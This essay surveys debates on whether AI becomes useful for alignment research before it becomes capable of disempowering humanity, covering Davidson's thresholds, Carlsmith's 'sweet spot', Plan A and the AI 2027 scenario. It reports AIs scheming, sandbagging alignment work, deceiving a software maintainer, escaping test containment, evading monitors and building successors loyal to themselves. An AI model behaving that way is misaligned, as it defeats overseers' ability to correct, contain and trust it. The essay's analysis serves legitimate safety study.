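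Davidson expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy. There is plenty of computer code to train on, and most of the work involves no physical objects. AI researchers also know their own tasks best and face less regulation than hospitals do, for example. AI therefore starts helping with research before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, so the interval begins earlier. The interval also ends earlier, because this help speeds up AI development and moves growth towards the hundredfold case.

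### Whether 20% marks usefulness or only economic importance

The calculation starts at 20%-AI because Davidson's model does, but that is a poor starting point for alignment research. When Davidson wrote, companies were spending about $20 billion a year on AI software research, while human labor worldwide earned about $50 trillion. Even if all of that spending had gone on wages, AI software research would have been 0.04% of the world's paid work, and alignment research is a small part of that research. Automating all of alignment research would therefore hardly change the economy-wide share, which could reach 20% through bookkeeping, customer support and translation even if AI automated no alignment research.

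AI seems to have begun helping as an assistant, the lowest grade of usefulness, when it could automate far less than 20% of cognitive tasks. In 2023 Davidson thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of them. In a 2025 essay on using AI labor for AI safety, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several jobs AI was already doing. It graded other models' outputs during training, labeled the functions of individual neurons, read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and picked out the transcripts in which a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

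20% may be too early for bulk labor. Davidson expected AI to do best, relative to people, on tasks with plenty of training data and short time horizons, where answers are easier to check than to produce and mistakes do little harm. Running a standard experiment on a small model fits that description fairly well, but judging whether an argument for a powerful system's safety is sound fits it badly.

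Suppose AI can do most alignment research only once it can do 50% of all cognitive tasks, and becomes dangerous at 60%. On the evenly spaced scale, getting from 50% to 60% takes about three times as much effective compute. That takes under nine months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and three months if it grows a hundredfold. If danger starts at 85% instead, the interval is two and a half years or about ten months. The view therefore depends much more on when AI can do most alignment research than one would think from Davidson's two percentages.

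The other end of the interval has the same problem. Few people work at breaking into computers or designing weapons, so AI could become superb at either without much effect on the share of tasks it can automate. Davidson's figures of 60% and 85% rest on the assumption that AI acquires the abilities needed to disempower humanity only after it has become broadly competent. That is plausible if a takeover requires a wide range of skills, but less so if a few exceptional ones would be enough.

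The 20% threshold marks when AI becomes economically important. The view doesn't depend on this threshold if someone defines the interval by how well AI can help with safety research and whether it can overpower people.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development. In this range, AI is capable enough to radically improve safety work, if people can get it to use those abilities, but the countermeasures in place leave it no more than a trivial chance of disempowering humanity.

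Besides alignment research, safety work here includes measuring and forecasting the risks of a new system, and slowing development when the risks are too high. AI could help slow development by finding deals that suit both sides of a negotiation, or by designing ways to check that neither side is cheating. Carlsmith notes that each kind of work may have its own range. For example, AI might be good enough to help countries coordinate before it is good enough to do alignment research.

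He cares about this range because AI labor could drive AI development while alignment research still depends on people. In that case, he expects AI to become too capable to control fairly quickly, unless developers hold back a great deal. Alignment research needs its own feedback loop, in which AI that people can use safely helps them make the next AI safe.

The upper end of the range depends on countermeasures, because the definition includes them. A model that could do a great deal of harm with open internet access and no monitoring might be unable to do serious harm in a sealed data center where other systems check everything it does. Conditions outside the data center also matter, since an AI that could seize power by hacking into other companies' computers has fewer options once those companies have secured their software.

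AI can do much of this work. Carlsmith suggests using it to find and fix security flaws, watch for AIs operating without permission, and detect attempts to manipulate people. It could also help develop cheap diagnostic tests and better vaccines, in case an AI tries to use a biological weapon. Useful AI can therefore raise the danger threshold. On the evenly spaced version of Davidson's scale, countermeasures that raised the threshold from 60% to 85% would add about 1.8 years at fivefold growth, but only seven or eight months at hundredfold growth.

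The danger threshold is also hard to locate because it depends on the countermeasures that companies actually use. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay distinguished the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right from the most capable AI that it could deploy safely given how well its staff really work together. He doubted that any company with more than about ten people had ever done everything right in a new field. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The agents were nowhere near disempowering humanity, but OpenAI had meant to contain them and failed. An estimate of the threshold that assumes careful containment would be too high for a company that contains its AI this poorly.

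The commenter also said that treating capability as a single quantity is an oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a simple model. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated versions and chosen the simple one. The simplification affects the result, though, because some skills count towards both conditions. An AI that writes excellent code is better both at running alignment experiments and at breaking into computers. If most of the useful skills are like this, the range is narrow, no matter how high the general capability level at which it starts.

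Carlsmith does not claim that people will get to use such a range. Some people deny that it exists, and he worries that AI may gain the skills needed for safety work later than those that speed up AI development. Even if the range exists, it might pass too quickly to matter, or people might fail to get useful work out of the AI during it. They might also find it hard to tell that they are in it.

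### Holding development inside the range

If developers can slow down or stop only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so inside the range. Suppose governments would tolerate a pause of at most two years. Pausing before AI is much help would give developers two more years of human research with weak assistance, while pausing inside the range would give them two years of research by large numbers of capable AIs. If developers wait until after the range, they will be working with AIs that could take over if they chose to.

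Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that a decade of alignment research by people alone would probably not be enough, but that a billion aligned AIs as good as human researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast, might plausibly finish in a few years (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026, podcast interview). Even at fivefold growth, the interval between 20% and 60% in the calculation above lasts barely three years. On his estimate, an interval that spans a wide range of capability could therefore still be too short to finish the research unless developers deliberately stay in it.

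Carlsmith has several doubts about this plan. Stopping in this range is frightening because AI there is close to being able to disempower humanity, and the countermeasures may be the only thing preventing it. Such AI is probably also good enough at AI research to drive very fast progress if a company uses it for that.

Carlsmith also questions whether the time available for a pause is fixed. An early pause could make a later one easier, because governments would have practiced working together and set up the necessary inspections. Developers who race ahead and promise to stop at the last moment give others good reason to doubt that they will, because by then they will have built up a lot of momentum. He concludes that the argument for saving restraint for this range is worth considering but not decisive.

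### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) lays out a detailed scenario for holding development. It presents this strategy, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check what the other is doing in its data centers. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The scenario holds development at top-expert-dominating AI, which arrives in the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, summarized the plan as quickly reaching AI as capable as top human experts and only then pausing, in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

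The authors chose this level because they think people could still control such an AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that people can oversee human-level work with their own judgment, because a human expert can look at what the AI was asked to do and say what it should have done. In the scenario, several AIs from different companies watch every AI at work. Other AIs try to get past the monitoring, and engineers strengthen it whenever one succeeds.

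Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the physical safeguards in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The data centers' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search everyone for storage devices. He does not think any of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

Kokotajlo expects that once the controls are in place, people would probably find their AIs are still misaligned. They would then spend a couple of years changing the training, studying the models' internals, and redesigning the models to make their reasoning easier to read. He hopes this would produce AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell, though with no guarantee about untested situations. Huge numbers of these AIs would then look for methods that do provide a guarantee. If they failed, governments could extend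 the pause.

The plan therefore uses AI first as supervised labor and puts it in charge only after that labor has produced good reasons to trust it. People don't need to trust the AI before it starts to help, so the plan is less circular than it may sound.

The view also relies heavily on countermeasures. Top-expert-dominating AI is at or beyond the top of Davidson's scale, and he guessed that AI capable of killing everyone would probably come earlier. The view and Davidson's guess can both be right if the controls in the scenario are much better than those he had in mind. If they aren't, the pause comes after the danger threshold, and people's safety depends on the AIs' goals.

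A pause at a lower level would be safer in that respect. Alexander explains that the plan doesn't simply go slower because arms control agreements tend to break down within a few decades, and sometimes much sooner. Under the plan's assumptions, a country could also hide about 1.5% of its chips, which might be enough for a secret intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train. If time is limited, it makes sense to spend it with the most capable AI that people can control.

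Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks waiting at this point has a serious downside. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), he points out that the plan holds back software while the world keeps building data centers. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it might take a day.

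Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's data centers if the other cheated. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, since it would lose its own data centers too and wreck much of both economies. He leans towards the opposite approach, in which countries stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly. But he concedes that more computing power would let developers use large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to oversee than smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

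*Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a mostly favorable review, questions whether the speed of an intelligence explosion matters most. After several years of research, people would know more about alignment, which could make even a faster explosion less dangerous. This, like the rest of the plan, depends on how much the research achieves. If it goes badly, the world will have more computing power but know little more about alignment.

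The scenario also describes a near-total halt to AI development, called Plan S. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author granted that Plan S might be better than Plan A. The authors don't recommend it, mainly because they expect an agreement on such a halt to be unstable and hard to get support for.

Kokotajlo himself is not confident that Plan A would work, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it. He does not expect people to solve alignment in time on the current path. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people using AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but he doubts that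 people would listen. Better containment would not answer this objection, because people could still accept a flawed safety argument from an AI that never tried to escape.

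## The view that an AI able to solve alignment is already dangerous

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any AI could solve alignment before it was able to take over. If they are right, people would have to trust an AI capable of solving alignment before they knew how to make one trustworthy. If they paused to let AI work on the problem, the AI they had would be either too weak to help or already able to take over.

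Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and, if it was honest, would tell people so. They think solving it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he saw no way for everyone to retreat to safe problems that need only weak AI.

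Joe Rogero explained the reasoning in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025). The post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence he wrote to address reactions to the book. He split his case into short posts so that readers could identify the claim they reject. Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments.

### From research ability to rebellion

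Rogero starts with a thought experiment from Greenblatt, in which AIs outperform top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers. The AIs are almost perfectly aligned with what their company wanted, so they try hard to do the right thing even where nobody can check. The company spends 20% of its resources on making later models safe and 80% on making them more capable. Greenblatt thought this would probably turn out fine. Rogero doubts that people could ever reach this situation.

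Research of this quality takes great ability. The AIs Greenblatt describes have better judgment than groups of human experts, think fast, and exist in huge numbers. Rogero is about 60% confident that this combination alone could be enough to take over the world.

Such an AI would also come to understand its own goals. People's instructions will contain conflicts and ambiguities, too many for it to ask about each one. If people tell it to ask only about the important ones, it has to decide which those are. A useful AI must therefore be good at working out what competing aims imply when taken together, and Rogero expects it to apply the same skill to its own aims. Alignment research makes this more likely, because the AI would spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why.

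An AI has a reason not to help people if it knows its goals differ from theirs. Rogero is more than 90% confident that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to question why it should do so. Such an AI could slip changes that nobody understands into its successor instead of openly refusing to help.

Rogero doubts that there is a level of capability at which an AI could solve alignment but could not defeat humanity or design a successor that could. If such a level exists, he thinks today's training methods are too crude to hit it, and companies competing to build more capable models would not stop there. The AI would also have to stay at that level for a long time while it designed its successors.

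The post's title is more absolute than his estimates. In a later post he gave 70% odds that any amount of thinking power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to defeat humanity, whether it belongs to one system or 100,000 working together. That leaves a 30% chance that some amount would be enough for even the hardest version of the task but not enough to defeat humanity.

Rogero's argument depends on the AI having a motive as well as the ability. He assumes the motive in this post and argues for it in others. He suspects that an AI able to solve alignment could also escape any controls, but he put off discussing controls in detail until he had studied them.

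### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt thinks people could get useful work out of misaligned AIs, even ones that know they are misaligned, by limiting what the AIs can do and checking what they produce. He agrees that people can't hand over all safety work to an AI too weak to rebel, because once they rely on an AI for everything, including the choice of what to work on, it could take over almost by definition. But he thinks AIs could do a lot of work under supervision before that.

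The main purpose of this work would be to align an AI only slightly better than top human experts, so that people could rely on it for the next step. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes the plan in more detail. The handover comes somewhat above the Superhuman AI Researcher on the AI Futures Project's ladder. Greenblatt and his co-author would defer to AIs no more capable than necessary, because they expect more capable AIs to be harder to oversee and more likely to be *scheming*, or pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. They don't think this limit would slow the work much, since these AIs might already run more than 30 times as fast as people.

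In the thought experiment, Greenblatt guessed that a company could run enough of these AIs to get three million years of labor per calendar year, with each AI working 50 times as fast as a person. A fifth of that for two months comes to 100,000 years of labor, which is what roughly 12,000 top experts would do in about eight years. In six months, the same workforce would do what those experts would do in 25 years. Greenblatt argues that anyone who expects things to go wrong from there has to believe that takeoff is very fast, that alignment is very difficult, or that a shortage of chips severely limits alignment research.

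He also disputes that the AIs would have misaligned goals. In a related discussion, he put the chance of scheming at this level of ability at about 40% if companies did only what was needed to make the AIs commercially useful, and he thought deliberate effort could lower it. Rogero replied that the whole plan is based on the premise that people can't yet build a powerful AI with the right goals, because if they could, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment.

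This objection is stronger against a plan to have one AI solve the whole problem than against a plan to solve it in stages. In a staged plan, people would have to align the first AI themselves, with help from weaker ones, and Greenblatt thinks this is much easier than aligning something wildly superhuman. The plan is circular only if aligning the first AI is as hard as aligning the last. Rogero thinks it is nearly as hard, because nobody knows how to put specific goals into an AI of any strength, and a method that really worked on a weak AI would mostly carry over to a superintelligence.

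### What each side means by solving alignment

Rogero and Greenblatt have different standards for an aligned AI. Rogero imagines two superintelligences, one acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through, and the other acting on what the AI would want under the same conditions. He would call the AI aligned if both would steer the world in a similar direction. Greenblatt asks only that an AI reliably pursue the aims people gave it when they depend on it for safety research and for handling the risks. The AI must be willing to accept correction, but it doesn't have to share human values in full.

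On Rogero's standard, partial success at alignment is almost useless. An AI with slightly wrong values would still get more of what it wants by seizing power, as would one with very wrong values, so whether people survive depends only on its abilities. Partial success can be enough on Greenblatt's standard, because an AI that accepts correction and tries to do good safety work can help fix its own remaining faults.

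Rogero and Greenblatt also have different levels of usefulness in mind. Rogero means AI that is in charge, while Greenblatt would first rely on large amounts of supervised AI labor and put AI in charge later. Both think an AI in charge is past the danger threshold, but they disagree about whether supervised labor can achieve enough beforehand to make the handover safe.

Rogero denies this too. He told Greenblatt that he didn't think AIs could make meaningful progress on alignment without catastrophically dangerous levels of competence. Recent results would already refute this claim if it covered all alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AIs outperformed 28 experienced people at reducing known failures such as deception. But benchmarks can measure those failures, and Rogero would probably not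 count a better score as progress towards an AI with the right values.

Someone in the same discussion compared alignment to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels will finish the job if there is only sand, but no number of them will get through bedrock beneath it. Early progress would be quick in both cases, so on this view AI's success with measurable failures is little evidence about the order of the thresholds.

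Redwood Research describes a more specific way the thresholds could coincide. Some of the work after a handover, such as deciding on an overall strategy, offers very little data to learn from, so an AI might have to learn from few examples as well as the best human experts do. But an AI that learned this efficiently could also train on far more material than a person can take in during a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Greenblatt and his co-author guess that a handover doesn't require this ability, though they aren't confident. They also think it's possible but unlikely that AI takes over before it can do all the safety work.

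Developers can influence to some extent whether AI becomes useful for safety work before it becomes dangerous. Redwood Research suggests improving skills that safety work needs but companies may neglect because they are hard to grade, such as philosophical reasoning and judgment under uncertainty. AI could then take over safety work at a lower level of general ability. But Rogero expects these same skills to make an AI notice and think through its own goals. Improving them would widen the range of ability at which AI is useful but not yet dangerous only if it helped with research more than with scheming.

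If Rogero is right, there is no point in delaying a pause until AI can help with alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, addresses the objection that a short pause might be enough because AI could do the alignment research. It argues that more capable AIs would be more likely to solve the problem, but that building them increases the risk of catastrophe. It adds that the early AIs would have to be either already aligned or controllable enough to do useful work anyway.

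### Whether the AI would have a reason to rebel

Rogero considers current models badly misaligned. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic disagrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most of them are pretty well aligned, and says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but he is still very worried about later models. So someone can reject Rogero's description of current models and still share his fear of the AI that would do alignment research.

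Greenblatt has since described how the goals could go wrong, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, the first AIs to automate AI research are sloppy rather than malicious. They cheat or pretend to have succeeded because training has rewarded results that look good. They then build the training tasks for their successors, and people understand less and less of what those tasks reward. Several generations later, the AIs are far more capable than people, and Greenblatt thinks they are pretty likely to be scheming by then.

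In this scenario AI becomes useful, at least for work that people can check, before it has any settled intention to resist. That favors Greenblatt's order over Rogero's, though the time between the two stages could be short. Greenblatt's median guess is that fully automating AI research would produce four or five years of ordinary progress in one year.

Recent model behavior also gives Rogero's view some support. Greenblatt recounts a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to slip malicious code into an outside software project. When the person who ran the project objected, the model created a second account to argue that the code was harmless. Greenblatt had expected models to misbehave less often as companies trained against it, but the worst cases to become more serious. This roughly held until mid-2026, when some newer models also misbehaved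 more often than he had expected. A model that deceives a stranger to pass a test has not worked out that its goals conflict with humanity's, but that behavior would already make it a bad alignment researcher.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AIs that aren't scheming to sabotage alignment research could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe. Researchers can't test a powerful AI by letting it do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. AIs could produce so much of this evidence that people miss errors common to all of it. The chance that AI research can support a handover may therefore be lower than the 60% chance Greenblatt gives that the AIs aren't scheming.

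In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-3 is misaligned but not scheming, and it genuinely tries to align its successor, Agent-4. Someone in the discussion offered it as a possible example of the level that Rogero says doesn't exist. Rogero answered that Agent-3 fails at the task, largely because it can't tell success from failure, and he guessed that the same lack of insight keeps it from noticing its own goals. If both abilities do depend on the same insight, an AI that is harmless because it doesn't understand itself isn't good enough to solve alignment.

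*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that each generation of AIs only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, and has more labor available for the job than the previous generation had. A critic answered that a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 50% chance of surviving 34.

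This calculation assumes that AIs never repair a fault they inherit. Redwood Research hopes instead that AIs which start out sufficiently aligned and sensible will make their successors more so. Greenblatt and his co-author think AIs with such a start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over competitors and other threats. They are fairly confident that this self-correcting process is possible, but say it is unclear how hard it is to start.

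A misaligned AI would also have an alignment problem, since its successor might not share its goals. It might refuse to build a successor, which would slow an intelligence explosion. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) thinks this is possible but doesn't want to rely on it. Human values may be unusually narrow, in that people could find a future terrible if it lacked one important thing. An AI with less exacting goals could accept a successor that only roughly shared them.

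### Barak's argument that there will be no gap in time

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, reached a related conclusion without assuming that capable AIs will rebel. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he discusses a plan to build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He doesn't expect there to be time between building the researcher and deploying powerful AI.

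One reason is that AI becomes good at some tasks long before others, and industries will adopt it at different speeds. An AI that can do every part of a safety researcher's job better than people needs even the skills that come last. By the time it exists, Barak expects companies and governments to be using AIs that lack some of these skills everywhere, including where they could do great harm. With many developers in many countries, nobody can hold back all of those AIs until the AI safety researcher is ready.

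Barak sets a high standard for usefulness and a fairly low one for danger. To be useful, the AI has to be a superhuman safety researcher. Danger begins once people depend on powerful agents for high-stakes work, which can happen well before any AI could disempower humanity. Barak does expect AI to make safety researchers much more productive before that, so he accepts that the lower grades of usefulness come early. He also thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, a view very different from Rogero's.

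His timing depends on how fast people adopt AI. He suspects that its economic effects will come considerably later than the technical abilities, and Davidson likewise expected adoption to take years longer than automation. If adoption is slow and the last research skills arrive quickly, there could be a gap after all. But a company can use AI for its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy, and this use matters most in the takeoff models.

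Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve alignment. He compares it to computer security, which depends on many layers of protection that take years to put in place. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Finding software flaws faster wouldn't help much without a way to send out secure updates. Likewise, an AI scientist's discoveries could go unused if developers hadn't already built the means to apply them.

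He concludes that developers should start this work now and always devote a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and protective measures. Safety work then grows along with capability, and nobody has to recognize the right moment to switch. He doesn't say how large the share should be.

Rogero and Greenblatt disagree about that as well. In one of Greenblatt's examples, a company puts 5% of its effort into reducing the risk of takeover. Rogero objects that if alignment is at least as hard as making AI more capable, a company that puts 95% of its effort into capability will get a capable, misaligned AI. Greenblatt has suggested that alignment research depends less on chips than capability research does, so plentiful AI labor speeds it up more. Rogero thinks this advantage would have to be enormous to make up for the difference in effort. A constant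 share solves Barak's timing problem but doesn't guarantee that alignment keeps up with capability.

### How likely danger is to come first

A small calculation shows which of these disagreements matter for the order of the thresholds. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either threshold. Suppose the best guess is that AI becomes useful at 2 powers of ten of effective compute above 20%-AI and dangerous at 3.25. On the evenly spaced version of Davidson's scale, these are the points where AI can do 60% and 85% of cognitive tasks. Suppose also that the error in each guess is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the guess.

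The gap between the thresholds then averages 1.25 powers of ten, with a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 1.41, and danger comes first about 19% of the time. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.63, and danger comes first about 2% of the time.

Errors in the two threshold estimates are correlated to the extent that they have a common cause. If every cognitive task turns out to need more compute than Davidson guessed, both thresholds move up. Other surprises, such as unexpectedly good countermeasures or an AI that is superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else, mainly affect one threshold.

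| Best guess for usefulness | Best guess for danger | Danger first, independent errors | Danger first, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 19% | 2% |
| 3.25 | 3.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.25 | 70% | 88% |

Rogero calls it a convenient coincidence for an AI to be smart enough to solve alignment and too dumb to rebel. But if an AI needs less ability, on average, to be useful than to be dangerous, no coincidence is necessary, because any AI between the two levels qualifies. His point that research and rebellion draw on the same abilities is a reason to expect a high correlation between the two levels. In the first row of the table, a high correlation makes it more likely that AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

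His conclusion depends on the averages, which depend on what counts as useful. The first row fits the view that bulk labor is enough. The last row puts usefulness at 100%-AI, which is closer to an AI that people could leave in charge of alignment. In that case, danger probably comes before usefulness, and a high correlation also makes that order more likely.

Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, there may be little time to use it. With the averages in the first row and effective compute growing a hundredfold a year, the chance that usefulness comes at least a year before danger is 30% if the errors are independent and 12% if their correlation is 0.8. At fivefold growth, the chances are 65% and 81%. A high correlation makes both very long and very short gaps less likely, so someone who is 98% sure that usefulness comes first may still expect to have less than a year to use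 it.

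## The view that danger begins when AI research is fully automated

Barak expects danger to come from the many weaker AIs that people will already depend on. Other forecasters and some AI developers look for it inside a single company, at the point where AI does all AI research or speeds it up by a stated factor.

People who hold this view worry about the successors of an AI that fully automates AI research, and don't claim that this AI could itself disempower humanity. It might be a superb machine learning researcher but a mediocre strategist, and people might still be able to stop it. But if AI research suddenly moves several times faster, its successors could be past the danger threshold within a year, leaving people only that year to learn how to check them.

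The view therefore depends on how much progress follows full automation, whether that progress extends from research to the skills needed for a takeover, and whether people can speed up their checks to keep pace.

### How much progress could fit into one year

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought give about 60% odds to more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and 40% to that much within four months. They give about 20% odds to more than ten years of progress in under a year, and 10% to that much within four months. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more computing power each contributed about half. Their model holds computing power fixed, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. A real company would probably keep adding chips, so the odds are too low in that respect.

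Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that ChatGPT from o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million more capable AIs thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each of these later AIs and the top expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one. That is well beyond what the AI Futures Project calls a Superintelligent AI Researcher, so if this estimate is right, the successors would pose a very different problem from the AI that built them.

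The starting speed is hard to estimate. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speedup of software progress is 2 to 32, with a median of 8. One of their sources is a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' answers implied that full automation would make software progress about 10 times faster when they were asked for the total effect, but 28 times faster when they were asked separately about each source of speedup, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments.

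In August 2026, Greenblatt's median estimate was four or five years of progress in a single year. He compared five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos. He estimated that training Mythos took a little over a thousand times as much computation as training GPT-3. To make that jump through software alone, a company would have to match Mythos using hardware from GPT-3's time.

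He thinks this is possible because companies can train AI directly on small research tasks with a clear score, such as getting a small model to a given accuracy faster. Machine learning researchers can also see partial success, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Improvements usually add up instead of interfering with each other, and he thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does.

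His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that many researchers were already trying to build reasoning models in 2022, but the method worked only once companies had far more computing power. If a shortage of chips limited progress then, it could do so again. Greenblatt answered that plentiful chips let researchers succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, and that a huge supply of skilled labor would help with those problems directly. Nobody has yet had enough AI labor to test this.

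Patel also distinguished the amount of progress from its breadth, since five years of progress in machine learning would not by itself produce an AI that could outmaneuver a skilled politician. Greenblatt expects broad progress, because current models are already fairly good at most kinds of research and not only at the tasks companies train them on. If AI fully automated AI research, he would expect AI that beats people at every job to follow, probably within a year. The view depends on broad progress as much as on the speedup, and there is less evidence that progress would be broad.

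The AI Futures Project's forecasts are more spread out. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. The model's own estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised both mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and its effects on the wider economy.

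The August 2026 revision, which allows for the time a company needs to train new models, makes the fastest of these outcomes less likely. Davidson and Houlden had tried a similar correction in their own model, and their main conclusion did not change. They still thought that progress, averaged over a year, would quite possibly be more than three times as fast as usual, and conceivably more than ten times. They did not expect it to be thirty times as fast without a completely new way of building AI.

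These forecasts overlap partly because the forecasters use each other's work. Davidson and Houlden rely on interviews done for *AI 2027* and on Greenblatt's estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Still, two to four extra years of progress in the first year is near the middle of all of them, and very little extra progress is within the range.

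### Alignment along the path of *AI 2027*

None of these forecasts includes the AI's goals. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI and states how much each one speeds up research and how loyal it is. The speedup applies only to algorithmic progress, so overall AI progress speeds up by less.

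| Model | Speed of algorithmic progress | Loyalty | Part in alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned, with some flattery | Helps people monitor Agent-3 |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | Misaligned but not scheming | Works on aligning Agent-4 and tests it |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 times | Schemes against the company | Does most of its tasks but holds back on work that might succeed or expose it |

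In AI 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist in the company's bottom quarter. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. AI 2027 therefore places one dangerous ability at a speedup of only 3, while the model is still mostly loyal.

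Agent-3 takes over coding. OpenBrain plans to align it with existing methods, monitor it, and then use it to develop better methods for the next generation. The safety team gives Agent-3 the same problem twice, wiping its memory in between, and compares the answers. The team also stages situations in which the AI seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. It deliberately trains some models to be deceptive to see whether its methods can correct them, and finds that in the worst cases they can't.

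Agent-3 becomes honest about machine learning results that people can check, but on other questions it tells them what they want to hear. People need several days to verify one day of its work. Its attempt to align Agent-4 fails because it can't reliably tell success from failure and the decision-makers are unwilling to give up much performance for safety.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training, most of which rewards success at difficult tasks. It ends up wanting to continue AI research and gain influence, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something else. OpenBrain already relies on it for research and cybersecurity and is about to let it design Agent-5, so it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of trying to break out of its data center.

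Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting some effort into doing them badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover, though none of this is proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

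In this story, the AI turns against its makers at about the time it becomes better than any human at AI research, which fits the view well. The story also includes roughly six months in which Agent-3 does a great deal of research and isn't scheming. If progress runs at 4 times its usual speed for three of those months, 10 times for two and 25 times for one, OpenBrain makes almost five years' worth of algorithmic progress while its human staff have only those six months to decide whether they can trust the result.

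But AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's disloyalty to its training, not to the speedup. The training rewards impressive results and can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. AI 2027 also assumes that by then the AIs think in a form that people can't read. If the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, it says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. The speedups could be the same in that version.

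The scenario also has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down and people stay in control. Both start from the same moment, with the same misaligned AI and fiftyfold speedup, so even in this scenario the outcome depends on what people do next.

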